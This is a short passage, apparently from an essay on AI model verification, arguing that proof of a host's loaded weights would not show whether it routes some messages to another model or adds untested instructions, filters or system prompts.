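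Even a perfect match would cover only the weights. The GNU Project admits a similar limit to the AGPL, since a program's published source code does not reveal what else a server runs. A host could prove that it had loaded the tested model and still send some messages to another one, as OpenAI's safety router does, or add untested instructions. To rule this out, the proof would have to accompany each answer and cover everything involved in producing it, including the system prompt, filters and router.
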